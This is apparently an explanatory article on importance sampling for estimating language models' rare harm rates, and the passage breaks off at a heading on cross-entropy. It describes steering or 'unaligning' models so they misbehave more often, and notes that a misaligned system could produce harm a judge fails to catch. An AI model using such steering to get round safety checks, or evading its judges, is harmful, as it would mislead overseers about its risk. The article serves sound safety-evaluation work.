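# Self-normalized importance sampling for rare harmful AI outputs: its variance, and whether coupled proposals reduce it

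## The harm rate and the cost of measuring it by plain sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. It is classically used to study rare events such as electrical blackouts or the failure of an insurance company. AI safety researchers now apply it to language models, whose harmful answers can be so rare that ordinary testing misses them. Self-normalized importance sampling is a variant used when the exact probabilities can't be computed.

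### What the harm rate is

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. The target model is the model under test together with its decoding settings, the rules for choosing tokens from those probabilities. For a fixed prompt, π(x) is the probability that the target model outputs x.

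A judge h decides which outputs count as harmful, with h(x) = 1 if output x is harmful and h(x) = 0 otherwise. The harm rate p is the probability that an output drawn from π is harmful, which equals the sum of π(x) over all harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one in substance.

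The yes-or-no answer usually comes from a graded score with a cutoff. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a language model fine-tuned for judging, which scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cutoff would give a different p, so a harm rate depends on the judge and its cutoff as well as on the model. Judges also make mistakes, which no sampling method can correct, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge fails to catch.

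For a distribution of prompts, the harm rate is the average of the single-prompt rates. One draw is then a random prompt followed by a random answer, and the arithmetic below is unchanged. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study a version where only the prompt is random, because the model always outputs its top-scoring token. They ask how often a random prompt makes a particular token score highest, for probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹.

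The two kinds of rate can differ greatly because p is very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without adversarial intent. Some rewrites shifted the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. One query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4, and its worst paraphrase had a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. An average over prompts may therefore depend mostly on a few phrasings.

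### Why small rates matter

If a model answers a million queries a day and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, since some days have none and others have two or three. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's volume at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which at the same rate would mean about 2,500 harmful outputs daily. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT by August 2026. These estimates are rough because they assign every message the same rate, although a request for a recipe and a request for a forged passport plainly carry different risks.

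Angell and colleagues also measured how much harmful behavior goes undetected when a model answers each prompt only once. They gave five open-weight models, all trained to refuse harmful requests, 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks (prompts engineered to defeat a model's safeguards). Each model answered every query once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with random sampling at temperature 1.0, which uses the model's own token probabilities unchanged. The table gives the share of queries that drew at least one harmful output.

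| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the ranking of models depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query.

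The right-hand column needs two cautions. The comparison is between greedy decoding and temperature 1.0, so it changes the target model as well as the number of tries. The more serious concern is judge error. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 samples per query it would produce at least one false alarm on about 63% of queries, even for a model that never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues do show outputs that are harmful on any reading, and a uniform false-alarm rate can't easily explain the large differences between models. Still, "at least one in 10,000" is a fragile statistic. It is better to measure the harm rate itself, although doing so by plain sampling takes many samples.

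### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling draws n independent outputs x₁, …, xₙ from the target model and reports the harmful fraction:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ)

Each h(xᵢ) is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring changes neither value, so the mean of h² is also p, and the variance of a single draw is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent draws divides this by n:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n

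For a rare event this number is always small, which is no comfort. An estimate that misses a rate of 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 1,000 has a tiny absolute error and is useless. What matters is the error as a fraction of p. The relative variance is the variance times the number of draws, divided by p²:

n · Var(p̂)/p² = (1 − p)/p

Dividing the relative variance by n and taking the square root gives the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true rate. At p = 1 in 10,000, the relative variance is 9,999. For a relative standard error of 10%, 9,999/n must equal 0.01, so n is 999,900, or about a million draws. That many are needed because a million draws contain about 100 harmful outputs, and a count of 100 typically fluctuates by about 10.

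Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a general rule of roughly 100/p draws to estimate a probability p with 10% relative error, or 10¹¹ draws for an event with probability one in a billion. Liu and colleagues quote on the order of 10⁶ samples for a probability of 10⁻⁵, which is fewer than Owen's rule requires. The two figures are consistent, because 10⁶ samples would yield only about ten harmful outputs and a larger relative error of about 32%.

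By this standard, 10,000 samples per query gives only a rough estimate, even though it already requires more than three million outputs per model across the 313 queries. At p = 1 in 10,000, it yields one harmful output on average and none 37% of the time. Seeing none does not establish safety, since a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000 would still produce no harmful outputs one time in twenty. Even ten harmful outputs in 10,000 leave a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Estimates of zero also make methods hard to compare because, as Parulekar and Liu point out, the usual error measures for rare probabilities use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the estimate, and neither is defined at zero.

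### Importance sampling

The way out is to draw from a distribution q, the proposal, that produces harmful outputs more often, and then to correct for the distortion. Each output gets a weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x), the factor by which the proposal under-produces or over-produces it relative to the target. Ordinary importance sampling averages weight times harm indicator over n draws from q:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

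Suppose a toy target has three possible answers. It refuses with probability 0.9999, gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00008 and gives harmful answer B with probability 0.00002, so p is 1 in 10,000. The proposal refuses half the time and gives A and B a quarter of the time each. The weight of A is 0.00008/0.25 = 0.00032, and the weight of B is 0.00008. If ten draws from the proposal give five refusals, three A's and two B's, the refusals contribute nothing and the estimate is (3 × 0.00032 + 2 × 0.00008)/10 = 0.000112. With two A's and three B's, it would be 0.000088. Both estimates are within 12% of p, whereas ten plain samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

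The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is exactly p. The proposal produces x with probability q(x), and the weight divides by q(x), so the two cancel and leave the sum of π(x)h(x). In the toy case, the average is 0.25 × 0.00032 + 0.25 × 0.00008 = 0.0001.

The cancellation requires the support condition, which is that q(x) must be positive for every harmful output the target can produce. If the proposal produced A half the time and never produced B, every A would carry weight 0.00016 and the estimate would converge to 0.00008. More draws would make this wrong estimate look more precise without correcting it. A proposal that produces B too rarely is almost as bad. If it produced B once in ten million draws, B would carry weight 200. The estimator would still be unbiased, but nearly every run of practical length would give an estimate that was too low. Angell and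 colleagues require q to be positive wherever π is, including for harmless outputs. Owen calls this stronger condition a safe harbour because it works for any quantity one averages.

Unbiasedness does not make an estimate accurate, and the variance depends entirely on the proposal. The relative variance of ordinary importance sampling is

E[w(x) | x harmful]/p − 1,

where the expectation runs over the target's own harmful outputs. Plain sampling is the case with every weight equal to 1, and the formula then gives (1 − p)/p as before. A good proposal makes the weights of harmful outputs small, close to p itself. In the toy case the relative variance is 1.72, so 172 draws give a 10% error instead of a million.

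Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, works through a larger example, the chance of at least 85 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. This chance is 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, and none of 100,000 plain runs had more than 75 heads. Using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time makes high head counts more likely. Each head then multiplies the run's weight by 1/1.4 and each tail by 1/0.6, so a run with exactly 85 heads has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

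A poorly chosen proposal can do worse than plain sampling. Owen estimates the probability, about 3 in 100,000, that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. When he quadrupled the average duration of every task, one draw out of 10,000 had 43% of the total weight. When he stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

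How far can this go? For a quantity that is never negative, such as a harm indicator, the answer is all the way to zero variance. The ideal proposal is

q*(x) = π(x)h(x)/p,

which is the target model restricted to its harmful outputs, in their original proportions. Every output it produces has weight exactly p, so a single draw would return the exact harm rate. In the toy case it gives A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time, and never refuses.

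Nobody can use the ideal proposal q* directly, because computing the weights requires p, the number being estimated. Drawing from q* is no easier. The obvious way is to sample the target and discard every harmless output, which takes 10,000 draws on average per harmful one, as many as plain sampling needs. *Rare event simulation*, Garnier's 2020 lecture slides, describes the ideal proposal as impossible to apply but useful for ideas. Angell and colleagues use it as a guide, choosing the proposal closest to q* from a family of deliberately unsafe versions of the target.

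### The two-class example

A simplified two-class example makes the later comparisons exact. The target produces harmful outputs at a rate p of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal produces them at a rate s, called its harmful share. Within each class, harmful or benign, the proposal's probabilities are proportional to the target's. Every harmful output therefore has weight p/s, and every benign output has weight (1 − p)/(1 − s). At s = 0.5, these weights are 0.0002 and 1.9998.

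The ordinary importance sampling estimate is now p/s times the harmful fraction among the draws. That fraction has variance s(1 − s)/n, so the estimate has variance p²(1 − s)/(sn). The relative variance per draw is (1 − s)/s, which does not depend on the harm rate p.

| Harmful share s | Relative variance | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (plain sampling) | 9,999 | about 1,000,000 |
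| 0.01 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | about 11 |

The last row is only a rough guide. The variance formula holds at any n, but treating its square root as an ordinary error bar assumes a large sample. With 11 draws at s = 0.9, the estimate can only move in steps of about 10% of p, and in 31% of runs all 11 outputs are harmful, which makes the estimate 11% too high.

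The example also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a real proposal never matches the target's harmful outputs exactly. The three-answer toy example had the same harmful share of 0.5, but its relative variance was 1.72 instead of 1, only because its proposal produced too many B's and too few A's.

All of this assumes that the exact weights are known, but sometimes π or q is available only up to an unknown normalizing constant, the total by which one must divide to get probabilities. *Optimality in importance sampling* (LLorente and Martino, 2025) divides the basic estimators into two families according to whether this constant is known. When it is unknown, self-normalized importance sampling (SNIS) divides the weighted sum of harm indicators by the sum of the weights, Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ), so any constant common to all the weights cancels.

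## Reweighting outputs when the sampled model is not the target model

Both estimators need the weight π(x)/q(x), or something proportional to it, for every output drawn. The probabilities of the toy target's three answers were listed, but a real model has far too many possible outputs to list. It does give a probability for each token, so we can compute the weight of a whole text by multiplying its token probabilities under each model and dividing the product for π by the product for q.

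### The weight of a whole output

Given a prompt c, the target model produces the output x = (x₁, …, x_T) with probability

π(x) = π(x₁ | c) · π(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · π(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where the last token is the marker that ends the output. The proposal's probability factors in the same way. Writing x_{<t} for the tokens before position t, the weight is a product of T ratios:

w(x) = ∏ π(x_t | c, x_{<t}) / q(x_t | c, x_{<t}) = exp( Σ [log π(x_t | c, x_{<t}) − log q(x_t | c, x_{<t})] )

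Software uses the second form because the probabilities themselves become too small to store. A text of 1,100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³³¹, which an ordinary 64-bit number rounds to zero. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, get the log probabilities by teacher forcing, which means running a model over a finished text and recording the probability of each token.

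For example, an output might consist of three tokens, "Yes", "certainly" and the end marker. The target gives them probabilities 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, and the proposal gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The differences in log probability, target minus proposal, are −2.996, −0.470 and 0, which sum to −3.466, and exp(−3.466) is 0.03125. Dividing the target's probability for the whole output, 0.009, by the proposal's, 0.288, gives the same number. Most of the correction comes from the first token, because the target is much less likely than the proposal to begin by complying.

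Some training methods replace the product with its T-th root, the geometric mean of the token ratios. The reason, according to *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025), is that if every log ratio lies between −L and L, the root stays between e^(−L) and e^L at any length, while the product can range from e^(−LT) to e^(LT). But as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the root does not correct exactly for the change of distribution. In the three-token example it would be 0.315, ten times the right weight. A training method may tolerate that error, but a harm rate computed this way would be wrong.

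### How the variance grows with length

Suppose that, for outputs drawn from the proposal, the log ratio of each token is roughly normal with variance v and independent of the others. Weights always average 1 under the proposal, because the sum of q(x) · π(x)/q(x) is the sum of π(x). For a normal log ratio this forces the mean to be −v/2. Over T tokens the log weight is then normal with mean −Tv/2 and variance Tv, and the mean squared weight is

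E[w²] = exp(2 · (−Tv/2) + 2Tv) = exp(Tv).

With v = 0.01, a typical token ratio is within about 10% of 1, but the mean squared weight is 2.7 at 100 tokens and about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens.

The effect on a harm-rate estimate depends only on the weights of harmful outputs. In the two-class example, each of these weights was p/s. If each is also multiplied by the length-dependent random noise just described, with mean 1 and mean square exp(Tv), the relative variance of ordinary importance sampling rises from (1 − s)/s to exp(Tv)/s − 1. The table uses v = 0.01 and s = 0.5. Its third column gives the share of draws that carries half of the total weight under the same normal model.

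| Tokens | Mean squared weight | Draws carrying half the weight | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1 in 6 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 20 | 1 in 24 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 44,000 |
| 3,000 | 10¹³ | 1 in 46 million | 2 × 10¹³ |

Plain sampling has a relative variance of 9,999 at p = 1 in 10,000. Under these assumptions, the proposal's relative variance exceeds that beyond about 850 tokens, even though half of its outputs are harmful. In the last row, a run of practical size would almost never include the draws that carry half the weight, so its estimate would be too low, with no visible sign of a problem.

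Reinforcement learning researchers call this the curse of the horizon. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) applies the name to language models and explains that the weight is a product over tokens, so small shifts at each token compound until a few samples dominate.

Real log ratios depart from the normal model, and the effective sample size can fall sooner than that model predicts. This size is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the actual sample. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured it from token ratios as a training model drifted away from the frozen copy that generated its data. Under a normal model, the effective sample size falls below half of the actual sample when the mean log ratio reaches −0.35. On Qwen3-1.7B it did so at −0.15. The disagreement was concentrated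 in relatively few tokens with large ratios, and such tails increase the mean squared ratio faster than normally distributed log ratios with the same mean would.

Concentrating the difference between the models in a few words can also help, though. A model that refuses and a version of it that complies may assign very different probabilities to the first few words and nearly the same probabilities to the rest, so a longer output adds little variance to the weights. If sampling switches from the proposal to the target partway through an output, every later ratio is exactly 1 and the remaining words don't change the weight. The variance depends on the total difference accumulated over the harmful outputs, and length is a good guide to that total only when the difference is spread evenly.

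### Reasoning traces, conversations and agents

Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Angell and colleagues extend their estimator to this case by treating the trace and the answer as one output, so the weight includes every token of the trace even if the judge reads only the answer. Leaving out the trace would require averaging the answer's probability over all traces that could have led to it, which nobody can compute. At 10,000 tokens, keeping the mean squared weight at 2.7 requires v = 0.0001, which means token ratios typically within 1% of 1. A proposal that reasons differently from the target throughout its trace cannot meet this requirement.

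A conversation adds text that neither model wrote. Its full probability under the target is a product of the model's turns and the user's turns:

π(x₁ | c₁) · u(c₂ | c₁, x₁) · π(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) · …

Here u is the probability of the user's reply given everything so far. The probability under the proposal contains the same factors u, so they cancel, and only the model's own tokens enter the weight. Angell and colleagues write the multi-turn estimator in this form, with a simulated user, but they did not run it, and their experiments cover only single answers from models without reasoning traces.

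The cancellation requires that the same rule turn a given transcript into a user's reply under both models. The replies themselves can differ, since a harmful proposal says different things. The tools an agent calls must also follow the same rule under both models. A calculator meets this condition, but a web search may not if someone logged the proposal's runs in March and asks about the target in June, because the same query now returns different pages. Hidden state also breaks the condition, such as a file that an earlier run left in the agent's workspace and that doesn't appear in the transcript. The weight is then missing a ratio of two unknown tool probabilities, which self-normalization doesn't remove because the ratio varies between transcripts.

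Per-decision importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000 for reinforcement learning, partly reduces the variance that comes from long outputs. It applies to tasks that give a reward at each step. The reward at step t depends only on what has happened up to step t, so its weight needs only the ratios up to that step. Later ratios average to 1, so including them only adds noise. When a judge grades a finished output, the only reward comes at the end and no ratios can be dropped. But some harms are complete before the output ends. If an agent deletes a database in its third turn and no later turn can change the verdict, the product of ratios through that turn is a valid weight, and the later ratios can be dropped. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* uses the same idea in training, with prefix ratios that avoid the variance from later tokens.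 The idea would be worth trying on agents, where the judge could mark the step at which the harm occurred.

The self-normalized estimator is also called weighted importance sampling in the same literature, for which that paper cites Thomas (2015). Researchers who work with recommendation and advertising logs call it SNIPS. Landesberg and Narayan trace the family back to survey sampling, including work by Hájek in 1964.

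Another way to avoid long products of ratios is to make the actions coarser. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a coaching system as a choice of tool and style in each turn, and reweights those choices instead of the tokens. It caps every ratio at 50, treats each turn separately, and doesn't claim an unbiased value for whole conversations. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses no ratios, and instead trains a model of the environment and simulates the target agent in it. Estimating a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 this way would still require running the simulated agent until it misbehaved, and the simulator would have to be accurate in the situations that are rarest in its training data.

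### Logs from another model

Outputs logged from an older checkpoint, an earlier saved version of the model, can be reused as draws. Estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation, and the weight formula applies unchanged.

In the best-documented attempt to reweight language model outputs, Landesberg and Narayan used Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, to estimate the average quality of other configurations. With raw self-normalized weights, the effective sample size was 0.7% of the logged answers for the larger Llama 3.1 405B and 0.6% for the same 70B model with a changed system prompt, or about 30 answers in each case. The estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Generating fresh answers from each configuration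 and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to poor coverage. For the configurations that really differed from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers resembled the target's typical answers, and reweighting cannot add answers that are missing from the log.

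This failure is a reason not to use whatever logs happen to exist, but it doesn't rule out a proposal built to match the target's harmful outputs, because average quality depends on typical answers and a harm rate depends only on harmful ones. If the older checkpoint was itself fairly safe, with a harm rate of 2 in 10,000, its harmful share is s = 0.0002 and the relative variance in the two-class example is 4,999. Even with perfectly matched classes, that only halves the number of draws needed. The log may still be worth using because its outputs already exist, but someone has to judge millions of them. The standard alternative is to draw fresh answers from the target, which is plain sampling.

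Often the probabilities aren't available either. Landesberg and Narayan reported in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support teacher forcing for chat models, and that they had found only one company hosting open-weight models that supported it reliably. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) compares meanings instead of using probabilities. It places answers from both models in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together, and chooses weights that move the old model's labeled answers onto the new model's unlabeled answers with the least total distance. Its estimates had lower errors than ratio-based ones when the models differed strongly. The method is better suited to estimating average quality than rare harm, because its only information about how often the new model does something comes from samples of that model. If the target produces harmful outputs with probability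 p = 1 in 10,000, there is an 82% chance that 2,000 samples will contain none.

### Temperature and truncation

Decoding settings are part of the target model, so the weight should account for them. Temperature τ raises each token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then at temperature 0.5 they have 0.81/0.82 = 0.988 and 0.01/0.82 = 0.012. Both models' probabilities can be adjusted this way at every token, so a difference in temperature is not a problem in principle. In practice, though, the software may report the wrong probability. If it draws the second token at temperature 0.5 but records the unadjusted 0.1, q is too large by a factor of about 8 for that token. Li and colleagues list this among the sources of mismatch in training systems, and their remedy is to make the sampler report the distribution it actually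 drew from.

Top-p truncation is more dangerous. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the target samples without truncation and complies with a harmful request only when its output opens with "Sure", which has probability 0.0001. A proposal truncated at 0.95 may never produce that opening, and the estimate will then be zero however many outputs are drawn. If only the target is truncated, the proposal just wastes some draws, because outputs that the target can't produce get weight zero. Truncating both at the same total is still unsafe, because the two models can keep different tokens.

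*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two fixes that training systems use. One applies the sampler's list of kept tokens to the other model, so that both distributions cover the same tokens. The other turns off truncation during sampling. Only the second is right for measuring harm, because applying the sampler's list to the target model changes the target, and the estimate would then be the harm rate of a model that nobody deploys.

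SNIS needs q to be positive wherever the target is, not just on the harmful outputs, because the average weight must converge to 1 (Owen, 2025, *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*). For example, a proposal might cover every harmful output but, because of truncation, be unable to produce a set of refusals that makes up 60% of the target's answers. Ordinary importance sampling would still converge to p, but the average weight would converge to 0.4, so SNIS would converge to 2.5p.

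### Quantization and numerical mismatch

Two copies of the same model can assign different probabilities to the same output if they are run differently. For example, one copy may be quantized, meaning its parameters are stored in fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Li and colleagues compared an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B with the 16-bit original and found a discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), which added up to 8.9 nats over long responses. Without quantization, the discrepancy was below 0.001 nats per token.

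The effect of the mismatch depends on which probabilities enter the weight. If the 8-bit copy is the proposal and the weight uses the probabilities that copy recorded, the estimate is still valid but noisier. If an analyst samples from the 8-bit copy but rescores its outputs with the 16-bit one, the proposal probability q is wrong. An offset of 8.9 nats makes the weight of a long response too large by a factor of about 7,300. Self-normalization would not correct this, because it cancels only factors shared by all outputs. At the same error per token, the weight of a 20-token refusal would be off by a factor of only about 1.5, so long harmful answers would get thousands of times too much weight relative to short refusals.

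The sampled and target models can assign different probabilities even when their parameters are identical, because training systems generally produce text with an inference engine, software built for fast generation, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far the two engines' probabilities differ. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the differences were about as small as rounding error would suggest. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network, the differences had a heavy tail, because a tiny numerical difference can change which parts are selected, which then affects all later layers. In a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, the upper bound on the error of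 exact reweighting was more than twenty times the bound without reweighting.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) likewise found small average differences with extreme exceptions. For some tokens the gap in probability reached 1.0, meaning one engine gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. A single such token is enough to make the weight of the whole output unusable.

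The clearest warning for evaluation is that reweighting can lose most of the effective sample size even when the sampled and target models are the same. As a control in the Chatbot Arena experiment, Landesberg and Narayan included a clone, which was the logged model with the same prompt and a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%. They suspect differences in how text was split into tokens, variation between calls to the hosting service, and accumulated rounding.

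Another check is whether the average weight is close to 1, which is the true mean for any two distributions that satisfy the support condition, however different they are. *Advantage Matching* (2026) tracked weights over whole outputs during training and found that their mean departed from 1. It attributed this to mismatch between the learned and sampling policies, but mismatch alone can't fully explain it. Either the recorded probabilities were not those of the sampler, or the sample was too small to include the rare large weights, and these problems need different fixes.

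Trainers usually respond to extreme ratios by capping them. Every term in a harm estimate is zero or positive, so with ordinary importance sampling, capping can only lower the estimate, and underestimating harm is the unsafe error. It is better to prevent the mismatch by running the target and the proposal in the same engine at the same precision, saving the probabilities at the moment of sampling, and storing token identifiers instead of text. Li and colleagues note that converting text back into tokens can give a different sequence from the one the model produced. They also warn against selecting responses by their outcome. An evaluation that discards unfinished outputs is no longer sampling from q, and if harmful answers tend to run long, it discards them more often than others.

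Reweighting requires deciding which copy of the model is the target. Users interact with the deployed model, including its quantization and inference engine. If that is an 8-bit copy, π should be the 8-bit copy's distribution, and an estimate for the 16-bit original measures a different quantity.

### When the normalizing constant is unknown

When a model is sampled token by token, its output distribution has no unknown normalizing constant. The token probabilities sum to 1 at every step, so the probabilities of all finished outputs also sum to 1, provided that generation always ends. This still holds after temperature changes, truncation, quantization or fine-tuning, and for a proposal made by altering the model's internal activations. The most common problem in safety testing, estimating a deployed model's harm rate on a given prompt, therefore doesn't require SNIS, though SNIS is needed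 for some other targets.

One is a distribution tilted by a reward. Let π₀ be a model, r(x) a score for each output and β a positive number that sets the strength of the tilt. The tilted target is

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs of π₀. Nobody can compute Z exactly, but draws from π₀ have weights proportional to exp(r(x)/β), and SNIS needs nothing more. If every harmful output scored 2 points below every benign one and β were 1, the tilt would lower a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.4 in 100,000. A model trained towards such a reward is a different matter. It again produces tokens one at a time, with exact probabilities, and only the ideal distribution that training aims at has an unknown constant. Angell and colleagues mention related work by Dorman and colleagues (2026), who sample from a model distribution tilted by a judge's score,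 using a Markov chain, a method that moves from one output to the next by random steps.

Tempering whole sequences creates the same problem. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete output to a power α and divides by a single total, π(x) = π₀(x)^α/Z. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sampling each token at temperature 1/α. Suppose a model begins with A (probability 0.55) or B (0.45), where A has two equally likely endings and B has only one. With α = 2, temperature sampling squares the first-token probabilities and picks A 60% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete outputs (0.275, 0.275 and 0.45) and picks A 43% of the time, because it favors openings that lead to a few very likely endings.

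*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to normalization. Temperature sampling divides by a separate, computable total at each step, while the power distribution divides once by a total over all outputs. The weight that corrects temperature samples to match the power distribution is therefore the product of the step totals, up to the constant Z. In the example, that product is 0.505 × 0.5 for each output beginning with A and 0.505 × 1 for the output beginning with B, so the B output counts twice as much as each A output. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies such weights token by token to sample reasoning outputs.

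A more practical case is reweighting prompts, since test prompts rarely occur in the proportions seen in deployment. Suppose half of a test set consists of ordinary medical questions, with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and half of chemistry questions, with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The plain average is about 5 in 10,000. If medical questions are 99 times as common in deployment, weights of 99 and 1 give about 2 in 100,000, which is 25 times lower. The total weight is easy to calculate for two categories, but for free text the relative frequency typically comes from a fitted model, such as a classifier trained to tell deployment prompts from test prompts, and its total over all possible prompts is unknown. Statisticians call this mismatch between test and deployment prompts covariate shift, and Landesberg and Narayan cite Shimodaira (2000) and Sugiyama and colleagues (2007) on reweighting for it.

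Only the prompt weights need normalizing here. One can estimate each prompt's harm rate by ordinary importance sampling with exact output weights, then average these rates using the prompt weights divided by their sum. Combining prompt and output weights in one self-normalized ratio would also be valid for large samples, but it would add the output weights' noise to the denominator for no benefit.

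Finally, some quantities are ratios by definition. A developer with an output filter may want the harm rate among the answers that pass it. This rate is the probability that an answer is harmful and passes, divided by the probability that an answer passes, and it remains a ratio even when every weight is exact. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and the filter stops 90% of harmful answers and 2% of benign ones. The harm rate among passing answers is then 0.00001/0.9799, or about 1.02 in 100,000. Plain sampling from the target is enough for the denominator, since 1,000 samples determine the pass rate to within about half a percent. Estimating the numerator requires the proposal, because harmful answers that pass the filter are rare.

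## Making a proposal that misbehaves more often, and what it has achieved

A good proposal produces harmful outputs often, and in roughly the proportions in which the target would produce them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give each requirement its own term in the relative variance of ordinary importance sampling:

relative variance = (1 − s)/s + D/s

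The first term depends only on the harmful share s. The second includes D, which measures mismatch within the harmful outputs. For each harmful output, let r be its share of the target's harm divided by its share of the proposal's harm. D, a chi-squared divergence, is the average of (r − 1)² over the proposal's harmful outputs. In the three-answer toy case, A made up 80% of the target's harm and 50% of the proposal's, so r was 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. That gives D = 0.36, and with s = 0.5 the two terms are 1 and 0.72, which add up to the 1.72 found earlier. In the two-class example, D is zero.

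Once the proposal misbehaves half the time, the first term is only 1, so reducing it further helps little. The second term has no upper limit and causes most of the problems in practice.

### Steering, mixing and switching

Angell and colleagues start from activation steering, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with some behavior while the model runs, without changing its parameters. A single number sets the strength of the shift. Stronger steering raises the share of outputs that are harmful, but it also makes the model's wording less like the target's.

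Suppose the target opens 60% of its harmful answers with "Sure" and 40% with "Here". A mildly steered version is harmful half the time and opens 75% of its harmful answers with "Sure" and 25% with "Here", which gives a relative variance of 1.24. A strongly steered version is harmful 95% of the time but opens 99% of its harmful answers with "Sure". Its relative variance is 16, because it produces harmful "Here" answers so rarely that each one carries a very large weight.

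Two further devices limit the weights. The first mixes the steered model with the target at every token:

q(next token) = (1 − α) · q_steered(next token) + α · π(next token)

Since q is never below απ, no token ratio π/q can exceed 1/α. If the target gives a token probability 0.3 and the steered model gives it 0.0003, the ratio is 1,000 without mixing and 9.9 with mixing at α = 0.1.

This limit applies to each token separately, so the ratio over five tokens can still reach 100,000. An older form of mixing chooses one of the two models at random for the whole output, so the output's weight can't exceed 1/α at any length. With α = 0.1, the relative variance would be at most about ten times that of plain sampling, however bad the steered model was.

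The second technique switches from the steered model to the target after a fixed number of tokens, so that only the tokens before the switch contribute to the weight. With a switch after five tokens and α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 32.

A drawback of switching is that the target may go back to refusing. Suppose the proposal produces a complying opening 90% of the time and the target then finishes 80% of those answers harmfully. The harmful share is 0.72, and if all of the target's harmful answers start with such openings, in the same proportions, the relative variance is 0.39. If the switch comes so early that the target finishes only 5% of these answers harmfully, the share drops to 0.045 and the relative variance rises to 21.

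### Choosing the settings by cross-entropy

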